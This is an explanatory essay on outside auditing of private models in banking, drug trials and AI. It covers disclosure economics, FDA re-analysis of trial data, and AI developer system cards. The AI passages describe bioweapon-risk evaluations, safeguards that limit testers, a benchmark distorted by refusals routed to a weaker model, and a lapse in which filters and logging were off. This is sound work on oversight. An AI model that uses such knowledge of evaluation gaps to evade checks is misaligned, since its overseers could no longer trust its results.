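# Third-Party Auditing and Disclosure of Proprietary Technical Models in High-Stakes Industries

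## What a third-party audit of a private model involves

In a third-party audit of a proprietary model, people independent of both the company and its customers check the company's claims about a model it keeps private. Banks have private models that estimate how much they could lose, drug makers have the patient data behind their medicines, energy companies have engineering simulations of their plants, and AI developers have the AI systems themselves. Public safety depends on all of these, but nobody outside the companies has seen the evidence for much of what they claim.

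When the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it judged that the model had not reached a risk threshold it calls CB-2. A model past that threshold, as Anthropic described it for an earlier version, could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel chemical or biological weapons. The evidence is in the system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. In one exercise, teams used the model to work through research scenarios, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees with Anthropic's conclusion,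 but he wants to know what higher number would have changed it.

A scientist who doubts the conclusion can't simply rerun the exercise. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos and the publicly available Claude Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organizations have to apply for Mythos. The safeguards block much of what a tester would need to ask. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, which is close to the claim's main subject.

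In June 2026 Anthropic itself called the same finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and in September it held its finding for the next version "with some uncertainty". The claim about weapons risk is probably right, but most people who might want to test it cannot.

### What counts as a model

A bank's loss model uses the bank's current holdings and a history of market prices to estimate how much the bank could lose on a bad day. A reactor risk model works through chains of equipment failures and operator errors, assigns each chain a probability, and adds the probabilities to estimate how often the core would be damaged. Because both models describe something in the real world, an assessor checks whether the description is accurate. The assessor can compare the bank model's estimates with market results every trading day. Serious reactor accidents are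 so rare that they provide little evidence of whether the reactor model's estimate is right, so the assessor has to examine its assumptions.

An AI system is different because the model is the product. Its behavior comes from a very large set of numerical parameters shaped by training, and even its developer cannot tell what the system will do by reading them. The assessor must therefore examine what the system does, across more situations than anyone could test.

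In a drug trial, the maker holds the patient records and the statistical analysis that show whether the drug prevents heart attacks. Any chemist can buy the pill and analyze its contents, but that won't show whether it works. An outsider who reads only the published result is in much the same position as one who reads only a system card.

### Self-reports, evaluations, audits and certificates

A self-report is a firm's own account of its safety, risk or compliance, produced without an outside check. One example is Anthropic's finding on CB-2, which is based on the bacteriophage exercise. That exercise is an evaluation, meaning a test of what a model does. Evaluations produce scores and observations, but someone has to define what counts as passing before a score can be judged a pass or a fail.

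An audit checks a firm's claims, controls or conduct against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems, treats verification as a separate activity. Verification means confirming that one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit can combine verification and evaluation, but it can also involve no test of the model, for instance when it checks whether managers followed the firm's own release procedure.

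Certification is a formal statement that a product or organization meets set requirements, usually made after an audit. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, treats an audit as broader than a "conformity assessment," which shows that something fulfills specified requirements. The glossary describes assurance as the justified confidence, produced by such work, that a system operates as claimed.

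Who conducts an audit matters as much as the kind of check, but sources label auditors inconsistently. Under the traditional scheme, used by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), an organization examines itself in a first-party audit, a customer or business partner examines a supplier in a second-party audit, and an independent certification body, accreditation body or regulator conducts a third-party audit. NTIA's glossary, however, uses "second party" for an auditor under contract, so an outside firm that a developer hires could be a second party under one definition and a third party under the other. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies "third-party" to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include a colleague from another department.

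The ANSI sense is the most useful because it excludes both the firm and the customer who wants the deal to go through. But it doesn't specify who pays the assessor, and that can undo much of the independence. A press release that calls a model "third-party tested" means little unless the reader knows who employs the tester and on what terms.

### Why firms keep models private

Companies usually give four reasons for secrecy: trade secrets, security, privacy and liability. Each is sometimes valid, but they tend to justify less secrecy than firms ask for, mostly because a good reason not to publish something often doesn't justify withholding it from an assessor.

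Publishing a trade secret destroys its legal protection, which lasts only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret. For an AI developer, releasing a model's parameters would also let anyone copy a product that was very expensive to train. Inspection under a confidentiality agreement avoids both harms. As Brundage and colleagues point out, companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. The case for secrecy is also weaker for test results than for designs, because a competitor learns little about how to build a model from hearing that it failed a safety test.

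Security is a sound reason to withhold anything that would help an attacker, including the details of weapons scenarios and of weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. It doesn't stretch to the fact that a safeguard failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking of dangerous answers, and had switched off the logging as well, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. When Anthropic later had one of its models read through the human side of the conversations, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Publishing all this gave nobody a recipe. (It's also a useful reminder that self-reports can contain very unflattering news. The trouble is that an outsider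 can't tell what else might have gone in.)

Privacy is a sound reason to keep raw records out of public view, because patients, borrowers and chatbot users did not agree to have strangers read them. An assessor can often work with records that have had names removed, or work on the firm's own computers. Removing names protects people less well in small groups, such as patients with a rare disease, where a few details may identify someone.

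Liability is the weakest of the four, though firms have cause to worry about it. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Neely (2026) notes in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that they accuse the company of making misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety. Courts have not yet tested the claim. Lawyers' advice deserves its usual protection, and there is a decent argument for giving working notes some protection too, since staff may write down fewer doubts if any of them could become evidence in a lawsuit. That argument doesn't justify hiding a finding that a product is dangerous, because the people at risk have the greatest need to know.

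### The five steps of an audit

Every audit has to get through access, testing, judgment, disclosure and consequence.

An assessor's access determines what it can check. When the nonprofit evaluator METR examined Mythos 5.2 for its ability to do AI research, it could send the model inputs and read the outputs, and it had some further information from a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR (2026) concluded that the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but for a broader understanding it refers readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information. Access varies widely between those two levels, and more documents don't always give an auditor more access. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks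 a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors most need access to people.

Auditors have to test the thing that the claim is about, which can be difficult. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt sent to Claude Fable 5, and they either refused the flagged ones or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a set of graduate-level science questions run by the testing company Vals AI, the score was 93.18% when the weaker model filled in for refusals and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither figure measures what the underlying model can do, although both partly reflect what a customer gets. Another tester, the ARC Prize Foundation, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the prompts for 30 days. Testers also need confidentiality, because a private set of questions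 loses its value once a developer might have seen it.

Judgment means comparing the results with a standard, preferably one set before the results came in. Mowshowitz's complaint about CB-2 is that the numbers went up and the company decided the increase wasn't enough, but a reader can't see how much would be. Where no agreed standard exists, assessors have to weigh several factors. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* records one commenter's view that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would make conclusions easier to defend in court, but probably less informative about risks that come in degrees.

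Disclosure gives an audit's conclusion to people who can use it. NTIA considers it critical to publish an audit's scope and method, because without them nobody can compare audits or tell how much each one covered. Publication should also cover the terms of the work. METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 opens with a note that METR worked unpaid and wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR signed off on the final version, so readers can take those terms into account. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public.

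Consequence is what happens when the finding is bad. A drug regulator can refuse approval, which stops the company from selling the drug. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the UK and the US have found safety problems in AI models that the developers then fixed before release. An audit requirement can also have little effect. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

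The steps of an audit depend on one another, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a bank claims that it will lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred, which implies two or three such days in a year of 250. If the bank gives the assessor an old version of the model, the assessor may run flawless tests on something that nobody uses. If the assessor gets the right version but tests it only on a calm year, the model passes. If the assessor picks a rough year and counts nine bad days, but nobody has settled how many are too many, the bank can argue that markets were unusual, and the assessor may well agree. Even if the assessor fails the model, the contract may send the report only to the manager who built it, or the bank's supervisor may read the report and ask for no change. In all of these cases, the bank can truthfully say that an outside expert examined its model.

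### How self-reporting came to be checked

Outside checks have often arrived after a disaster. Aviation is a partial exception, because industry leaders themselves pushed for the US law of 1926 that made some certification mandatory, in the belief that aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without it. Even there, Brundage and colleagues note, much stricter standards had to wait for accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. The main dates for the industries that matter here are these:

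- 1933–34: After the stock market crash of 1929, US securities laws bring in independent accountants to certify the accounts of companies that sell securities to the public.
- 1938: After a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide kills more than 100 people, US law requires drug makers to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it.
- 1962: After the thalidomide tragedy, US law also requires them to prove that a drug works.
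- 1996: The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from several countries, lets banks set their capital for market losses with their own models, provided that supervisors approve the models and the banks compare predictions with results.
- 2021: New York City passes its law on audits of AI hiring tools.
- 2024: Government institutes in the UK and the US test AI models from leading developers before release.
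- 2026: Anthropic gives six METR staff access close to that of its own risk teams, and METR can publish its assessments without the company's approval, subject to redactions in set categories.

The AI entries have much less legal force behind them than the earlier ones. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that outside assessment was voluntary, only a few developers took part, and most assessors had no more access than an ordinary user. They define auditing as requiring deep access to non-public information, and by that definition no one was yet auditing the leading AI developers.

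## Why firms leave things out when they report on themselves

A firm that reports on itself can mislead people without lying, by publishing only its good results. In 1981 two economists argued that this shouldn't work, because sensible buyers would treat a missing result as a bad one. The reasons their argument fails explain much of the purpose of outside checks.

### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose closed boxes hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may be vague about the number, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller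 therefore does best by stating the exact number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never buy again, the seller with the most to gain from misleading them.

Suppose firms have safety scores spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each firm knows its score and can prove it for free, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If no firm publishes, buyers expect 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 gains by publishing. The firms that are still silent then average 0.25, which gives those between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to publish too. The remaining silent firms average 0.125, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a firm with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

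Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for "persuasion games", in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses what data to show a decision-maker. The decision-maker responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the interested party discloses everything. If real markets worked this way, a law against lying would make mandatory disclosure unnecessary.

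The argument applies only to claims that someone can check. Grossman's examples include the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can verify cheaply after the sale. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, however, is too vague to disprove. An AI developer's claim that its model is "safe" has the same problem unless the developer says what it tested and what would have counted as a failure.

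Firms may also stay silent because disclosure costs them too much. *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes by Jiang (2025), describes a 1983 model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure costs the firm something, for example by helping its competitors. A firm then publishes only if its score minus the cost is higher than what buyers would pay a silent firm. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cut-off for publishing is twice the cost, so a cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth of firms silent. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith thinks such costs are the likelier explanation for silence when a firm clearly has the information, such as when it redacts contracts that it must file with the US securities regulator.

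### Firms that may have nothing to report

Firms can withhold information even when disclosure is free and buyers can check what is disclosed. Milgrom's proof that firms will disclose everything assumes that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption he calls extreme. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives one reason managers might withhold information whose release wouldn't hurt the business, which is that some firms have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. Buyers who see no result can't tell whether the firm never ran the test or ran it and did badly, so they give silent firms some benefit of the doubt. Firms with bad results can then stay silent and pass as untested.

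The even spread of scores makes it possible to work out how many firms do this. Let q be the chance that a firm has no evidence, and suppose that firms with evidence stay silent if their score is below some cut-off t. The silent firms are then a mixture. A share q of all firms is untested, with an average score of 1/2, and a share (1 − q)t is hiding a score, with an average of t/2. The average score of all silent firms is

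[q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)t].

A firm exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so its score t must equal this average. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

(1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = √q / (1 + √q).

(Jiang derives a condition for any spread of scores, and this is the special case where the spread is even.)

If q = 0.25, the square root of q is 0.5, so the cut-off is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Of 1,000 firms, 250 have no evidence. The other 750 do, but the bottom third of them, also 250 firms, withhold it. Buyers therefore see 500 silent firms, half of which have nothing to disclose and half of which are hiding something. The silent firms' average score is one third, so buyers aren't misled on average, but they can't tell a decent untested firm from one that knows its product is dangerous.

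The formula has a less obvious consequence when q is small. The share of all firms that are silent works out at exactly √q, which falls much more slowly than q does:

| Firms with no evidence (q) | Cut-off score | Silent firms, as a share of all firms | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
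| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even a little doubt about whether firms were tested lets many of them withhold bad results. If only one firm in a hundred is really untested, nine others can do this, because outsiders can't tell which of the ten was untested.

This is why a duty to test can matter as much as a duty to publish. Under a duty to publish alone, a firm that expects bad news can skip the test and truthfully say it has nothing to publish. A firm that did run the test can claim that it didn't, and outsiders may be unable to tell. In the model, a duty to test that outsiders can verify brings q down towards zero, which is enough to restart the unravelling because everyone then knows that a silent firm has a result.

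Where a general duty to test isn't practical, requiring firms to disclose which tests they ran achieves part of the same effect, because outsiders can then tell a withheld result from a test that was never run. Smith suggests that drug trials fit Dye's model well because outsiders can't predict when results will arrive, so an unpublished trial can look just like an unfinished one. A list of tests still leaves firms an excuse for silence when tests can be inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller that stays silent when it knows its product is bad, and so passes as one whose test was inconclusive. The list therefore needs to show whether each test was conclusive.

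Readers also need to know how many tests a developer ran to interpret the results it reports. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, and finds that the seller will report the most favorable ones. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1, and reports the best five. Those five will average about 0.86, although all 20 will average about 0.5. Milgrom's buyer knows how many results the seller has and assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst one reported. A reader who doesn't know whether the developer ran five tests or 20 can't make that correction.

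Outside information can also force results into the open. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extend Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news from another source. The bad news makes investors think less of a silent firm, so a firm with a mediocre result now gains by publishing it to show that things aren't as bad as people feared. Its sudden openness reveals that it had the result all along. An independent test can therefore be useful even if it is much cruder than the firm's own, because a poor score gives the firm a reason to release better evidence. (If the firm still says nothing, that is informative too.)

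### How people read silence

All of this assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption with a simple two-player laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on whatever the sender disclosed. The researchers also asked players what they believed, so they could compare senders' expectations with receivers' actions.

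Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about the information withheld from them.

Suppose scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1, as before, and everyone knows that every firm has tested its product, so Dye's excuse is gone. Half of the buyers still assume that a silent firm is average and value it at 0.5, while the other half correctly work out the average score of the silent firms. If firms care about the average of all buyers' valuations, those scoring below one third stay silent, the same cut-off as when a quarter of firms had no evidence. (At that cut-off the careful buyers value a silent firm at 1/6, and the average of 1/6 and 1/2 is 1/3.) The half-and-half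 split is invented rather than taken from the experiment, but the example shows that a duty to test may not be enough when readers are trusting. Regulators would then also need to require firms to publish their results.

Jin and colleagues found the excess trust "in the absence of repeated feedback", and most people who read safety reports probably don't get such feedback. A player in a laboratory can learn after each round what the sender was hiding, but someone who reads a bank's risk report or an AI developer's system card may not find out for years, if ever, what it left out. A column on the economics site VoxEU about the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". One way is for an assessor or regulator to publish the full list of expected tests and mark the ones the firm didn't report, so that readers don't have to notice the gaps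 themselves.

### When firms report their own violations

Firms publish more bad news than these models predict. Smith notes that managers often release forecasts of poor results, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candor or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters had been off is consistent with such motives. Regulators can also encourage disclosure by reducing penalties for firms that come forward.

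*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how much lower the penalty must be for firms to report their own violations. Let s be the full penalty for a violation that the authorities discover, p the chance that they discover it, and r the reduced penalty for a firm that reports itself. A firm that cares only about its expected costs will report if r is no more than p × s.

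Suppose the full penalty is $10 million and the chance of detection is 20%. Staying silent costs the firm $2 million on average, so it will report only if the penalty for reporting is $2 million or less, a discount of at least 80%. If the regulator only halves the fine, reporting would cost the firm $5 million, and it will stay silent.

In the model, such a large discount doesn't encourage violations, because a firm deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay $2 million either way. The regulator saves money because it doesn't need to inspect firms that have already confessed. If 300 firms out of 1,000 have violated the rule and all of them report it, inspecting 20% of the rest takes 140 inspections instead of 200. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a certain $2 million instead of risking $10 million. Early reports can also limit the harm, for example by allowing the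 cleanup of a toxic spill to start sooner.

Kaplow and Shavell think that the discounts offered for self-reporting are often too small. They also point out that some firms underestimate the chance of detection, some know that they are unusually unlikely to be caught, and some don't realize that they have broken a rule. The main worry with private models is the firms that know they are unlikely to be caught. If the only evidence of a violation is inside the firm, the chance of detection may be close to zero, and then even a small penalty for reporting is enough to discourage it. A bank that under-reports its trading risk can make the same calculation.

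An outside audit raises the chance that a violation will be detected. If a $10 million fine is halved for firms that report themselves, the firm will come forward once that chance reaches 50%. If inspectors come 20% of the time and miss 30% of violations, the chance of detection is 14%, and the firm will report only if doing so costs no more than $1.4 million. So a weak audit misses violations and also gives firms less reason to admit them. Field studies disagree about whether more inspections lead to more self-reports in practice.

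### Evidence from environmental enforcement

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a version of this bargain on a large scale since the 1990s. Under its audit policy, a firm that finds its own violation, promptly discloses and corrects it, and prevents a repeat can avoid part of the fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, note that the relief doesn't cover the part of the fine that takes back what the firm saved by breaking the rule, and that firms can't be sure how the EPA will handle criminal prosecution.

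Suppose $4 million of a $10 million fine recovers what the firm saved and $6 million punishes the violation. If reporting waives only the $6 million, the firm still pays $4 million, so under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, reporting makes sense only if the chance of detection is at least 40%. For a paperwork mistake that saved the firm almost nothing, reporting costs almost nothing.

Pfaff and Sanchirico compared all the cases filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with violations that regulators had found on their own. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* summarizes their findings that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and that over 90% of disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping. This fits the incentives well, but it doesn't prove that firms were hiding worse violations, because paperwork errors may be common and easy to find.

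Reporting minor violations could still be a sign that a firm is well run. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied whether self-reporting indicates effective self-policing. Regulators treated it as though it did, and moved enforcement effort elsewhere. Firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been deserved. The environmental result is probably more persuasive, since sites that inspectors visit less often tend to have fewer recorded violations anyway.

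In Toffel and Short's 2008 working paper, facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for those with clean compliance records. The study found no such evidence for facilities with more troubled histories. A regulator that cuts inspections for every firm that comes forward would therefore relax checks on some of the sites that most need them.

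## Drug trials: advance registration and re-analysis of raw data

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its trials before they start and hand over the patients' data when they finish. FDA staff then redo the main calculations. For decades, though, doctors saw only what companies and their researchers chose to publish. Comparing those publications with the FDA's files is an unusually good way to measure what self-reporting leaves out.

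### What the regulator receives

The first document is the protocol, or trial plan, which sets out who can take part, what dose they get and which measurement will decide whether the trial succeeded (the primary outcome). A statistical plan adds how the company will compare the groups and handle patients who drop out. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) explains that companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application, and must later report the results using the methods they chose in advance. A company that chose heart attacks as its primary outcome can't switch to headaches after seeing the data. It also can't avoid reporting a failed trial by pretending the trial never happened, as firms can elsewhere.

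When the trial ends, the company sends the FDA a clinical study report, which can run to thousands of pages, and two datasets. The first contains each patient's measurements. The second contains the same information rearranged for analysis, and reflects the company's decisions, such as which patients to exclude. The FDA also asks for the computer code behind the main results, so its statisticians can rebuild the second dataset from the first, rerun the company's analysis, and check whether the result holds under different assumptions. Inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare the data with the original medical records.

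A made-up trial shows why patient-level data matters. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo. Side effects cause 20 of the drug patients to quit, and 48 of the remaining 80 get better. In the placebo group nobody quits and 50 get better. If the company counts only patients who finished, the improvement rate is 60% for the drug and 50% for the placebo. A reviewer who counts the dropouts as failures gets 48% for the drug, which is worse than the placebo. Someone who reads only "60% of patients who completed treatment improved" can't do the second calculation, because that sentence doesn't include the number of dropouts.

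Journal editors and reviewers usually work from a manuscript of about a dozen pages, without the data, and doctors get the published article. Even other regulators have seen less than the FDA. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, has mostly relied on companies' own reports and analyses, and began a pilot on using raw trial data only in 2022.

### Models submitted as files

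Drug companies also send the FDA working models. A pharmacometric model describes how the body handles a drug and how the drug's effects depend on the amount in the blood. Companies use such models to choose doses for patients the trials barely included, such as those with weak kidneys.

In the simplest case, for a drug injected into a vein, total exposure equals the dose divided by clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug. Suppose a typical patient clears 10 liters of blood an hour, and the company's model puts clearance at 5 liters for patients with kidney disease. The same dose would give those patients twice the exposure, so the company proposes reducing it from 100 mg to 50 mg. The FDA asks for the dataset and for the model's code and output at each main stage of development. With these, a reviewer can refit the model without one doubtful assumption and might find a clearance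 of 7 liters, in which case the matching dose is 70 mg and 50 mg would undertreat these patients. The reviewer probably could not have discovered this from a description of the model.

It's less clear how the FDA will handle AI models. Its drug center dealt with more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The main document on how to check these models, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is a nonbinding draft. It covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not those that companies use to discover drugs.

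The draft sets out seven steps. The company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. Risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The risk is high in one of the FDA's examples, where a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. It is medium in another, where a model checks images of vials for the right fill level but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. A wrong volume could still cause serious harm, but the second check means the manufacturer relies less on the model.

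The FDA may want details of a high-risk model's inputs, architecture, parameters, training data and more, but very little about some low-risk models. However, the plan a company submits only describes the model, so it gives reviewers less than a pharmacometric model they can run.

The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, when Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it as awaiting final form. The FDA and EMA had issued ten general principles that January. Since then the FDA has lost both its commissioner, Marty Makary, and its chief AI officer. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quotes Tala Fakhouri, the drug center's contact for the draft, as saying it's unclear who now leads the agency-wide work. (Anyone looking for newer material should know that the FDA now calls AI "super intelligence", under an executive order of September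 2026.)

### What the FDA saw and what doctors saw

Turner's team collected the FDA's reviews of trials for 12 antidepressants the agency had approved between 1987 and 2004. Some reviews were on the FDA's website, and the rest came from colleagues who had obtained them through freedom-of-information requests. The reviews covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The team then searched the medical literature for each trial and wrote to the manufacturers about any they couldn't find.

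| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared successful, whereas the FDA had judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive. Eleven articles presented a questionable or negative trial as positive by highlighting another result as though it were the primary outcome. Nine of them left out the real primary result.

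The drugs also looked stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues measured strength by effect size, the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores (the standard deviation). The effect size was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journal articles, about a third higher. If the standard deviation on a depression scale were 8 points, the drug's advantage over placebo would be about 2.5 points by the FDA's data and 3.3 points by the journal articles'. The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

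The paper gives enough detail to divide that inflation roughly between missing trials and the way authors wrote up the published ones. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone give an effect size of 0.37, so missing trials account for about 0.06 of the gap and the write-ups account for the other 0.04. Checking every published article against its protocol, without knowing about the unpublished trials, would have corrected less than half of the error.

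Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They found that each drug still beat placebo. The literature overstated a real effect, which is less serious than reporting a nonexistent one but still matters to a patient weighing a modest benefit against side effects.

A follow-up suggests that reporting has improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four drugs approved from 2008 to 2013, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) were openly published as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs on the follow-up's slightly different count. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals.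 In absolute terms, this inflation was half that for the older drugs, but as a proportion it fell only from about 32% to 21%. It disappeared when the analysis included only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

Two of the four drugs accounted for all the remaining problem. Six of their negative trials were missing from the literature, and the follow-up's list gives no public registry number for any of the six, possibly just because they were older. The other two negative trials, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a combined article with a positive result. The article pooled the trials and also changed how dropouts were handled. The planned method carried forward each dropout's last score, while the new one fitted a statistical model to all the scores. Many statisticians prefer the new method, but it was not the planned primary analysis. When Turner and colleagues pooled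 the two trials using the planned results, the effect size was 0.10 and could easily have been due to chance.

### Three drugs that outsiders re-analyzed

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, or Vioxx, in 1999. The following year, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described VIGOR, a trial in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The article reported 17 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and 4 among those on naproxen, an older painkiller, and suggested that naproxen might protect the heart. It left out three more patients on rofecoxib who had heart attacks after the cut-off date for counting heart problems, which was earlier than the one for stomach problems. The FDA had the data on these patients and released its analysis for a public meeting in February 2001.

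Three cardiologists, Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, used that material in a 2001 *JAMA* article to calculate that serious cardiovascular events such as heart attacks and strokes were 2.4 times as common on rofecoxib as on naproxen. The FDA added a warning to the label in 2002, but the drug stayed on sale until September 2004, when another of Merck's own trials found about twice the risk on rofecoxib as on placebo. Later that year Jüni and colleagues pooled the earlier trials in *The Lancet* and concluded that the danger had been detectable by the end of 2000. In this case outsiders had the data and analyzed it in time, but the audit failed at its last step, acting on the findings.

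The case also shows that regulators can re-analyze only the data they receive, and that they depend on the company to send follow-up data too. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) studied company documents disclosed in lawsuits over rofecoxib. By April 2001, Merck's staff had pooled two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems and found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. Psaty and Kronmal found that Merck did not promptly give this analysis to the FDA. The count it reported left out deaths that occurred long after patients had stopped taking the drug.

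Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents. Keller and colleagues (2001) described it as effective and generally well tolerated. An FDA reviewer judged it a failed trial the next year, but Keller's article remained the version that doctors could read. In 2015 the *BMJ* published *Restoring Study 329*, a full re-analysis by Le Noury and colleagues that followed the original protocol. On the main depression scale, average scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. The re-analysis also counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-harming behavior, compared with 5 in the 2001 article.

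Much of that second finding came from the raw records. GlaxoSmithKline, the manufacturer, gave the researchers access to about 77,000 pages of patient forms through a remote computer link. They spent around 1,000 hours on the forms of only a third of the patients, and found events that earlier summaries had missed or filed under vaguer labels such as "emotional lability". Statistical checks can't catch this kind of mislabeling, because the error is made before the data reaches a spreadsheet.

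The dispute over the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) was mostly about access to trial data. Governments spent huge sums stockpiling the drug, partly because they believed it prevented serious complications. The Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, had reached a similar view in 2006, relying on an article that pooled ten trials paid for by the manufacturer, Roche. In 2009 a Japanese pediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that only two of the ten had been published in full. The Cochrane team asked Roche for the complete study reports and got them only in 2013, after years of correspondence and a public campaign by the *BMJ*.

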